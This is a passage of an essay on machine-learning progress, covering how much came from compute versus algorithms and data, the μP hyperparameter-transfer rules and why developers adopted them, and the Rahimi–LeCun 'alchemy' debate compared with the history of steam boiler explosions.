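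Chinchilla's predicted loss was 0.057 lower than Gopher's, but nobody could have worked out from that figure that it would score much better on truthfulness and no better on toxicity. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6% with no examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. When the two models wrote freely, the average toxicity of their text was almost the same, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher on a scale from 0 to 1.

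Rare behaviour is even harder to detect from the average loss. Suppose a larger model becomes much better at predicting one token in a million, perhaps a step in a dangerous chemical procedure, and its loss on those tokens falls by 5. The average loss falls by 0.000005, far less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points.

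## How much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from ideas

Scaling laws predict how much a model will improve with more compute if the kind of model stays the same, but the kinds of model have changed a great deal since AlexNet. People who cite the bitter lesson often take it to mean that progress came mostly from compute and little from ideas. Researchers have tried to measure whether this is true.

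### Converting ideas into compute

Researchers usually measure the contribution of a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose a team needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5 with an old method and 2 × 10²⁰ with a new one. The new method has a gain of 4, so it helps as much as having four times the compute. If the team's compute budget also grew 16-fold, the two changes together are equivalent to a 64-fold increase in compute. Because the factors multiply, researchers divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. The method accounts for ln 4 / ln 64, or one third, of the progress, and compute accounts for two thirds.

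Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. But the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while efficiency at AlexNet's level improved 25-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 80% of the combined increase.

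The figure of 44 is uncertain. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown still thought that 44 was probably too low, because it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

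*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) added a term for publication date to the Chinchilla formula and fitted it to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months. That trend implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while the compute actually used grew a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. A separate calculation, which averages how much each factor lowers the predicted error, puts compute's share between 60% and 95%.

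Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000. The fit also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho admits that this is clearly false, and that correcting for it could reduce the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. He calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper.

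### Taking a transformer apart

In November 2025 Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They used ablation, which means replacing one part of a model with an older version and measuring how much worse the model performs. They tested versions of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

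The largest gain, 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better optimiser gave a gain of 1.67, a newer way of encoding each token's position 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

They then compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can use every earlier token directly. The separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs, multiply to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

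Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each old part in a modern car would therefore overestimate how much each new part had contributed. Deep learning relies on ablations, which can mislead in the same way, so a series of careful experiments can still add up to the wrong total. The size of the discrepancy depends on the method of comparison, though. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves lowers the 7.9 to 5.9.

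Some inventions are hard to test in such a small model, so the team took estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

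Gundlach and colleagues explain this by proposing that some gains are larger in larger models. To test this, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to each family. The part of the loss above an estimated minimum of 1.9 fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is training compute.

Such a small difference in exponents has large effects. Let the old method's loss above the minimum be aC^(−p) and the new method's bC^(−q). If the old method needs compute K to match the new method at compute C, then

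aK^(−p) = bC^(−q)

and the gain is

K/C = (a/b)^(1/p) C^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows with compute C as C^0.39, so ten times the compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The measured gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. By contrast, putting four older components back into the transformer lowered its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089.

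The team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable model's budget in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, mainly mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose gains depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The largest LSTM was trained with about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates more than 100,000 times beyond the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. In the version of the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930,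 about twice the later figure, but already put the scale-dependent share close to 90%, so the share is more trustworthy than the total.

This share covers only the gain the team could reconstruct, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. If the missing gains are the same at all scales, the share drops to about 72%. The share could instead be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grew with compute, reaching a factor of 7 in one and 20 in the other, instead of staying at 2.

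The 3.7 for Chinchilla's rule comes from a calculation that assumes developers had followed Kaplan's advice, and nobody knows how many did. The calculation also uses the rounded constants that Besiroglu and colleagues criticised, and with their corrected constants it gives about 2.4. The lower figure wouldn't change the 88%, because the experiments measured the gap between LSTMs and well-proportioned transformers, and the calculation only divides that gap between the two changes.

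A more serious doubt is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. As a precedent, they note that plain gradient descent long seemed much worse than the Adam optimiser for training transformers, until another team found settings that nearly closed the gap.

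### What small experiments can miss

If the extrapolation is roughly right, ideas mattered enormously. Researchers who believed they needed only scale could have kept scaling LSTMs, but matching a 2023 transformer would have taken about 1,300 times as much compute, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which only the very largest training runs of that time approached.

The estimated gain from switching to a transformer depended on the amount of compute. It was less than a factor of ten at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, and well over 1,000 at those of 2023. Much of that growth came from larger budgets and required no new invention.

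No formula can divide this growth fairly between the transformer and the compute, since neither would have produced it alone. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model researchers use as the baseline. In one projection by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as compute budgets rise, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero.

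This fits Sutton's argument better than it fits the slogan. The scaling exponent is a reasonable measure of how general a method is in Sutton's sense, and an LSTM has a stronger built-in assumption than a transformer about how to process text. But people had to invent the transformer, as Whiteson's "sweet lesson" would predict.

The results also give experimentalists reason to distrust small trials. A researcher who compared the two networks only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have picked the right one but seen no sign that its advantage would grow a hundredfold. Other ideas might do worse than the standard method in a small model and better in a large one. Hugging Face's rule that a team can safely discard a change that hurts at small scale would eliminate such ideas. Small trials can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many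 ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Theory that compares two methods at only one size could mislead in the same way. A theory that predicted the exponents would be much more useful, because researchers could use it to identify the better method before paying for a large run.

Researchers also don't always need a large run to see that a gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. They could do this because they trained each kind of network at many sizes and compared the slopes, much as Khatri and colleagues recommend for reinforcement learning. Large trials are still necessary to find out whether the slopes hold, and nobody has done one for the LSTM.

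### Better data

Better training data also accounts for some of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in data with improvements in models since GPT-2. GPT-2 trained mostly on about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open collections covered far more of the web, and some used a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation of their result, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data.

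Ho also thinks that data explains much of the apparent progress in algorithms. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he notes that progress of tenfold a year, his best guess for the current rate, would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs aren't very different. Better data would also explain why models improved in the year before he wrote, when training compute grew little.

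This evidence is awkward for the bitter lesson because choosing good text takes human judgement, even if developers increasingly train a classifier to apply it. "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", which Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is limited but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, data selection is another idea whose value depends on scale, but it becomes less valuable as compute grows, not more.

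Estimates of the current rate of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because they treat data differently. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds data and model size fixed and finds that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) counts everything that helps a newer model match an older one with less compute, including training done after pretraining, and finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

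### Whether scaling produced the ideas

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were already scaling up. If so, growing compute helped produce good ideas as well as reveal the value of existing ones.

To show why this matters, they start from an extreme case in which algorithms are useless without the compute to exploit them:

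capability = min(A, T) × T

In a hypothetical model of AI progress, capability depends on A, the quality of the algorithms, and T, the training compute. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to a million doesn't change capability, but raising T to 1,000 increases it a hundredfold. If AI worked this way, a field that stopped buying chips would soon stop improving, no matter how clever its researchers were.

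Their alternative is what economists call directed technical change, in which inventors look for ways to use whatever is becoming plentiful. A laboratory that expects ten times the compute next year has an incentive to look for methods that work well at that scale. A laboratory with a fixed budget lacks that incentive and couldn't test such methods. It might instead find better ways to use small training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues say academic groups already do to some extent.

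They offer this as a possible explanation and have not tested it directly. The transformer fits it fairly well, because its inventors wanted a network that could process all the tokens of a text in parallel and so make full use of modern chips. Forethought adds that scale makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, a good implementation might have been 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even a terrible one might have been 100 times as efficient, and researchers could hardly have missed it.

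Other examples suggest that ideas can come before the compute that makes them useful. Ho thinks that training on human feedback and training models to reason step by step would both plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. But people had these ideas, or could have had them, when models were still small.

If scaling did direct the search, the historical record is weak evidence against small-scale research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining methods improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the leading models. But the best-funded laboratories were looking for methods that work at large scale during that period, so we can't infer from these rates how fast small models would have improved if the same people had worked on them instead.

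## Hyperparameter transfer and why some theory is adopted

A laboratory can usually afford its largest training run only once, so its engineers can't test several learning rates at full size. They can tune a small model instead, but its best learning rate may not suit the large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image networks with widths (units per layer) between 256 and 8,192. The best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest.

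Hyperparameter transfer uses a scaling rule to convert a small model's settings into settings for a large one. The best-known rule came from mathematical theory, and several language model developers have adopted it. This makes it a useful case for studying when researchers who prefer experiments will use theory.

### Keeping each step the same size

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

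y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The Adam optimiser rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by about η, the learning rate, in one step. The directions of these moves aren't random. The gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by an error signal that all the unit's weights share, so the moves tend to match the pattern of the inputs. When the network next sees a similar example, the n small changes add up instead of cancelling. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the output shifts by about

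Δy ≈ ηn

At the same learning rate η, a layer 32 times as wide would shift 32 times as far, and training could become unstable. To keep the shift the same at every width n, η must be proportional to 1/n.

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.008. Each step can then shift a unit's output by about 0.008 × 256 ≈ 2. At width 8,192, the same rate could shift it by about 66. Dividing the rate by 32, to 0.00025, brings the shift back to about 2.

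The initial weights follow a different rule because they are random. Their contributions mostly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n, and weights with a typical size of 1/√n keep it about the same size as width grows. Between widths 256 and 8,192, the typical weight size falls from about 0.063 to 0.011. The output layer's weights become correlated with their inputs during training, so its initial weights should be smaller, about 1/n, and its learning rate should also fall as 1/n.

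The embedding table's learning rate should stay the same as the model gets wider, because the network looks up one row of the table for each token and doesn't add anything across the width. If an engineer divided one global rate by 32, the embeddings of a wide model would stay almost untrained.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the first version of these rules while studying what infinitely wide networks can learn. They called it maximal update parametrisation, or μP, because it lets every layer change as much as possible while keeping the signals bounded. *Tensor Programs V* extended it to Adam.

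In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove an exact result for the special case where a wide network is built by copying the hidden units of a narrow one. Each hidden unit is copied k times, and every weight that reads from a copied unit is divided by k, so the two networks give the same outputs. If Adam trains both on the same data, with the learning rates for those weights also divided by k and one minor Adam setting adjusted, they keep giving the same outputs at every step. A network made of copies is no more capable than the original, so in practice the researchers add a little noise to let the copies develop differently.

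### The original tests

For their first large test, Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, then used the best one to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The new settings gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published ones. When the team copied the small model's settings without applying μP, training diverged.

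They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 and was comparable on their benchmarks to a GPT-3 model twice its size. When they retrained it with OpenAI's original settings, the loss was 2.03.

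Some of the improvement in the GPT-3 comparison may come from two other differences between the models. The team meant to use the same form of attention in both but mistakenly used an older form in the baseline. They also trained the μP model with more precise arithmetic than the baseline, because numerical problems kept making it diverge. The test still shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller could work well at full size.

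### Why the small model gives the right answer

Yang and colleagues ended by saying they couldn't explain why the best learning rate stabilizes at a smaller width than the loss does. Hyperparameter transfer is useful only because of this difference. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but its loss must still be clearly worse, or there would be no reason to train the large model.

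*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a condition for when it is worthwhile to tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Suppose the loss at width n exceeds its infinite-width limit by about n^(−α), and the best learning rate differs from its own limit by about n^(−β). Near its minimum, the loss rises as the square of the error in the learning rate, so using the rate from a small model of width n raises the large model's loss by about n^(−2β). Transfer is worthwhile if 2β is greater than α. If α and β are both 1, for example, quadrupling the small model's width reduces its loss gap to a quarter and the extra loss from transfer to a sixteenth.

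μP alone doesn't guarantee this. In one artificial problem, the best learning rate changed abruptly at a width of 8,192, so an engineer who tuned narrower networks would have chosen a poor rate for wider ones. In language models, Ghosh and colleagues found that a few directions in each layer's updates produced most of the fall in loss, and that these directions contributed almost equally at every width. The remaining directions helped wide models more. They conjecture that the first group determines the best learning rate, which would explain why a narrow model can find it.

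Engineers were using hyperparameter transfer before anyone had formally proved that it works. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Soufiane Hayou gave the first formal proof of transfer across width, and it covers only linear networks. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) says the proof shows that the best learning rate converges, but not that it converges fast enough to be useful.

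### Weight decay and embeddings

More recent experiments suggest that μP often works for reasons other than those in its original derivation, which assumes that changes to the weights line up with the inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment while training language models with up to a billion parameters, and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start. One cause is that each step averages over a batch of about a million tokens, while a layer has at most about 6,000 inputs, so the change that suits one token is mixed with interference from all the others.

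Once the alignment has faded, wide and narrow layers should change by about the same fraction of their weights at each step. Weight decay can achieve this. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. After enough training, the fractional change per step is proportional to √(ηλ).

In the earlier example, μP cuts η from 0.008 to 0.00025. If λ stays at 0.1, the fractional change falls by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, and the wide model learns too slowly later in training. If the engineer raises λ to 3.2, ηλ stays at 0.0008 and the fractional change stays the same. In the experiments, learning rates transferred well only when λ rose this way. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's lower learning rate mainly helps at the start, when it acts as an extra warm-up. A stronger warm-up could sometimes replace it, but needed tuning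 and was less stable at high learning rates.

This is a serious correction to the original account, which listed weight decay among the settings that don't transfer. It doesn't count against theory in general, because the copying argument requires the same adjustment. Under AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, the two networks that Ma and colleagues describe stay identical only if the weight decay λ rises by a factor of k when the learning rate η falls by the same factor.

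In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) started with a standard transformer whose learning rates all fell as 1/n. This network differed from μP in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations of those differences. Raising the embedding learning rate was enough to make the standard network transfer about as well as μP. Their result doesn't conflict with the one on weight decay, because they took the lower rate for hidden layers as given and tested what else was necessary.

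### Deeper models, experts and longer runs

μP was a theory of width, but developers also make models deeper, divide them into experts and train them for longer. Depth has been the hardest of these changes to handle. One rule, CompleteP, divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers L, while an older one, Depth-μP, divides it by √L. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that the CompleteP approach transfers learning rates across depth with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of weights together, and that the Depth-μP approach does not. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) finds that Depth-μP is the right rule for a variant of Muon that keeps each matrix at a fixed size. Engineers therefore can't assume that a rule for one optimiser will work for a close relative.

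In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (2026), Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues derived rules for mixture-of-experts models that also cover the number and size of the experts. They tuned models that used 38 million parameters per token, and the settings still worked well in models with about two billion parameters in total. The rules assume that the fraction of experts in use stays the same. *Complete-muE* (2026) reports success with a simpler procedure, in which developers tune an ordinary model once and reuse its settings as they add experts.

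The fixed-size variant of Muon provides the clearest measured gain. With a learning rate tuned on a model with 208 million active parameters, it was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The baseline also used a version of μP, so this figure reflects the combined effect of a better optimiser and its transfer rules, not the benefit of using transfer rules over using none.

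For longer runs, researchers mostly fit the rule to experiments. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* does so because "there is no clear theory" of how the learning rate should change with the number of training tokens. It finds that the best rate falls as the number of tokens to the power −0.32, so training on ten times as much text requires about half the learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a nearly identical power of −1/3. The agreement between different optimisers may reflect a common mechanism, but researchers can use the number without knowing what that mechanism is.

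### Who uses the rules

Kakao, a South Korean technology company, combined theory with a fitted formula to set the learning rate for a model with 155 billion parameters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, used μP to handle the increase in width. They then trained a model a quarter as wide on about 500 billion tokens at several learning rates, fitted a line to the best rates, and extended it to ten trillion tokens, which gave a learning rate of 0.000385.

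The final run used about 98 times as much compute as this search. Without μP, the team would also have had to vary the model's size, which they estimated would have required nearly five times as much compute for the search. μP therefore saved compute equal to almost 4% of the final run's. The final run was stable and the model scored well for its size, but no one can tell whether 0.000385 was the best choice without more runs at full scale.

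Kosson and colleagues list other developers whose published recipes use variants of μP, including Cerebras, Cohere and the teams behind MiniCPM and Falcon-H1. The evidence about the largest companies is less direct. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used μP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI, but the citation doesn't prove that OpenAI used the method.

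Other developers fit the whole rule empirically. Kim and colleagues cite DeepSeek's first large language model, whose developers fitted its settings to the compute budget, and the "Step Law", which fits the learning rate to model size and the amount of data. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) compared fitted learning rates with μP by training mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. The models with fitted learning rates did consistently better on benchmarks.

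This is the best evidence that engineers can do without the theory. It tests one set of μP rules, including additions for weight decay and run length, so another version might have done better. But fitting can also take little compute. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) fitted the learning rate on shorter runs, using less than 20% of the compute of a full-scale search. Training at the fitted rate would take only 2% more compute to match the results of the best rate.

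### What gets a theory adopted

One explanation for μP's success is that researchers adopt theory when it saves compute. μP gives engineers a number to put in a configuration file. Generalisation bounds seem to support this explanation, since they give little help in choosing settings and engineers seldom use them to plan a run.

However, saving compute doesn't guarantee that a method will be adopted. Nagwekar (2025), in *Towards Guided Descent*, a thesis on optimisers, describes KFAC, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss to take better steps. One version trained BERT 18% faster than Adam, yet Adam remained the industry standard. Nagwekar mentions that such methods require knowledge of several branches of mathematics, and they also add computation and code to every step. Muon, which Nagwekar places in the same family, is much simpler to run, and Kakao used it to train its 155-billion-parameter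 model.

μP is also easy to use. Yang and colleagues released a software package that applies the rules to an existing model with a few extra lines of code. Jiang and colleagues needed an advanced branch of statistical physics to justify their rules, but an engineer only has to read a short table of exponents.

Being easy to check probably matters just as much. An engineer can train models of three widths at several learning rates and see whether the same rate works best each time. It takes even less compute to run a few training steps at different widths and measure whether the signals inside the network grow with width. Generalisation bounds can't be tested in a comparable way, because a correct bound can't fail, and a training run can only show that a loose one is uninformative.

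The same rules can also convert a large network's settings for use in a small one. When a network of width 8,192 diverged during training, Yang and colleagues converted its settings for a network of width 256, which diverged too. Using the small network, they discovered that attention scores were blowing up much sooner than they could have with the large one. In another project, a language model with six billion parameters kept failing, and they reproduced and fixed the problem in a model with 100 million. Here theory made experiments more informative, which should appeal even to researchers who strictly put experiment first.

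These cases suggest that developers adopt a theory when it gives them a number they can use, a small experiment can check that number, and the theory is easy to apply. Their motive is to save compute. Fitted scaling laws meet the same conditions, which would explain why developers move so easily between theory and fitting, or combine them, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla and Kakao did for its learning rate.

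The hypothesis rests on only a few cases, and personal connections could explain some of them. The researchers who developed μP worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, where they could test it on models that few university theorists could have trained. A better test would take many theoretical results from the same years, score each on how much it saves, how easily it can be checked and how easy it is to use, and then see which ones developers adopted. None of the work on μP includes such a test.

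A theory can also meet all of these conditions when its explanation is partly wrong. Engineers used μP for years before anyone showed that its main assumption fails early in training, and they had little reason to care while the learning rates transferred. They have more reason to care when they work outside the conditions of the original tests. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), particle physicists adopted μP to reduce tuning but saw clear instability in their largest networks. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), learning rates transferred across width but not to a much deeper image model, though that test also changed the dataset. Engineers who know only that the rule usually works can't predict which of its parts will fail on a new design, so they have to run the experiment or go back to the theory.

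## The dispute over whether practice should wait for theory

Most methods for training neural networks have less theory behind them than μP does. In December 2017, researchers argued openly about whether this matters, when Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at the NIPS conference for a ten-year-old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". Alchemists made useful discoveries, and the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but that nobody understands well.

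### The alchemy exchange

Rahimi gave several examples of fragile training. One team's training broke after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. In two other cases, adding up the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution. He also showed a small two-layer network on which gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum.

A week later, Rahimi and Recht corrected some of this in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). The rounding failure was an ordinary software bug. The Adam optimiser scales each step using a running average v of past squared gradients, which starts at zero and changes at every step:

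v_new = β₂ v_old + (1 − β₂) g²

Here g is the latest gradient and β₂ is normally 0.999. The new rounding rule turned 0.999 into 1. This can happen, for example, in a number format with eight significant binary digits, which has no values between about 0.996 and 1. The last term then disappears, so v stays at zero and the optimiser divides by zero.

The two-layer network had a condition number of 10²⁰, so the problem was vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others. A colleague thought this was suspiciously high, but Rahimi and Recht got similar behaviour with 10⁵. Textbook theory helps explain such failures. If a valley curves 100,000 times more sharply across than along, the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the larger curvature. Each step then covers at most 0.002% of the remaining distance along the valley, so training can look stuck when it is only very slow.

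In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complex ones only when they have practical importance. He compared complaining that engineers lack a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics.

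LeCun also considered the complaint dangerous. He blamed the same attitude for the decade in which researchers abandoned neural networks for methods with proofs. He compared them to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else. One of the methods he dismissed was random features, the subject of the prize-winning paper. His history is only partly right, because support vector machines had good results as well as proofs. According to the streetlight blog post, someone who wants to understand the terrain rather than find the keys can sensibly start where there is light.

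LeCun told Rahimi to fix the problem himself by working on theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that a colleague had already given him the same advice, but that a small group had found it hard to make progress. He agreed that alchemical methods are important, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." He complained that newcomers struggle to learn the good intuitions that experienced engineers develop by running many experiments, because researchers discuss whole models instead of small building blocks. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would teach those intuitions.

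The addendum defines rigour mainly as better experiments. Rahimi and Recht wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to explain a complex system. They objected to "trying things until they work", but wrote that they weren't asking anyone to slow down.

Nobody in the exchange wanted practice to wait for theory, although LeCun argued as if Rahimi did. The two sides disagreed about who should explain why methods work. LeCun expected theorists to explain an invention later, once it mattered enough, while Rahimi and Recht wanted inventors to test their own explanations as they went. Rahimi and Recht's position is compatible with the experiment-first norm, as long as some experiments are designed to find out why a method works.

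They had a good practical reason not to put this off. Engineers adjust their networks until the usual optimisers can train them, so a better optimiser may do worse on those networks. A researcher who looks only at the final scores will reject the new optimiser without realising that engineers had chosen the network to suit the old one.

*Google AI Expert* reports that in 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and run sanity tests on its results. Rahimi had argued that carelessness might be acceptable in developing a photo-sharing service, but that AI was becoming too important to society to develop that way.

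### Steam boilers

LeCun's example of the steam engine is a good test of that argument, because people used steam engines widely before they understood them, and many died as a result. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) had already compared steam engines with computers that control dangerous equipment.

Watt thought high-pressure steam too dangerous to use, but American steamboat builders took the risk. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first commercially successful steamboat to 1807 and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat to 1816. Over the next three decades, 230 American steamboats blew up.

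The basic mechanics were simple. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = pr/t

where p is the steam pressure, r the boiler's radius and t the thickness of its wall. At 100 pounds per square inch, a boiler 36 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick has to bear 7,200 pounds per square inch. But this calculation helps only someone who knows how much stress the metal can take, particularly when it is hot, and Americans had done no systematic research on that.

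But they had plenty of explanations for the explosions. A reputable engineer thought that water added to an overheated boiler turned instantly into explosive steam. Steamboat men in the West believed that boilers exploded only when the pressure rose suddenly.

In 1830, after an explosion at Memphis killed perhaps 60 people, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society of craftsmen and scientists in Philadelphia, to investigate. The Institute estimated the cost of its experiments at about $1,500. One team built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure. It also blew up boilers in a quarry and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one.

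French law required boilers to contain a metal alloy that would melt and give warning if they got too hot. The Institute discovered that steam pressure could force some of the ingredients out of the alloy, making it less reliable, and solved the problem by enclosing the alloy in a tube. A second team measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

The Institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837, but Congress took no interest. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati with more than 300 passengers aboard, and 117 survived. Congress then required inspections, but inspectors had no real way to stop a boat that failed until a stronger law passed in 1852. Boilers on land kept exploding. A blast at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905 killed 58 people and led to a national code for boilers. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes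 decades of largely empirical progress, in which designers and operators learned from accidents.

LeCun is right that practice could hardly have waited for theory. In 1824 members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines on steamboats, though they had almost no information about the engines. A ban until someone had a good theory might have lasted for decades and deprived the country of much of its transport. Boilers also had to exist before anyone would study why they exploded.

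Thermodynamics would not have protected steamboat passengers from boiler explosions. Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, the year a boiler explosion in New York Harbor killed more than a third of the people aboard the *Aetna*. His theory gives the limit on how much work an engine can get from heat, but it can't predict when a boiler plate will tear. The Franklin Institute's experiments were much closer to what Rahimi and Recht asked for. They were simple and controlled, they corrected beliefs that experienced engineers held, and someone could have run most of them years earlier. The steam engine's importance wasn't enough to produce these explanations, because someone also had to decide to pay for them.

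People didn't strictly need to understand boiler explosions to devise precautions, and understanding them wasn't enough to get precautions adopted. In 1817 a committee in Philadelphia couldn't determine why boilers exploded, but it still recommended pressure tests and a safety valve locked against tampering. The state legislature ignored the recommendations. An effective law did not pass until 15 years after the Institute's reports, so politics caused much of the delay.

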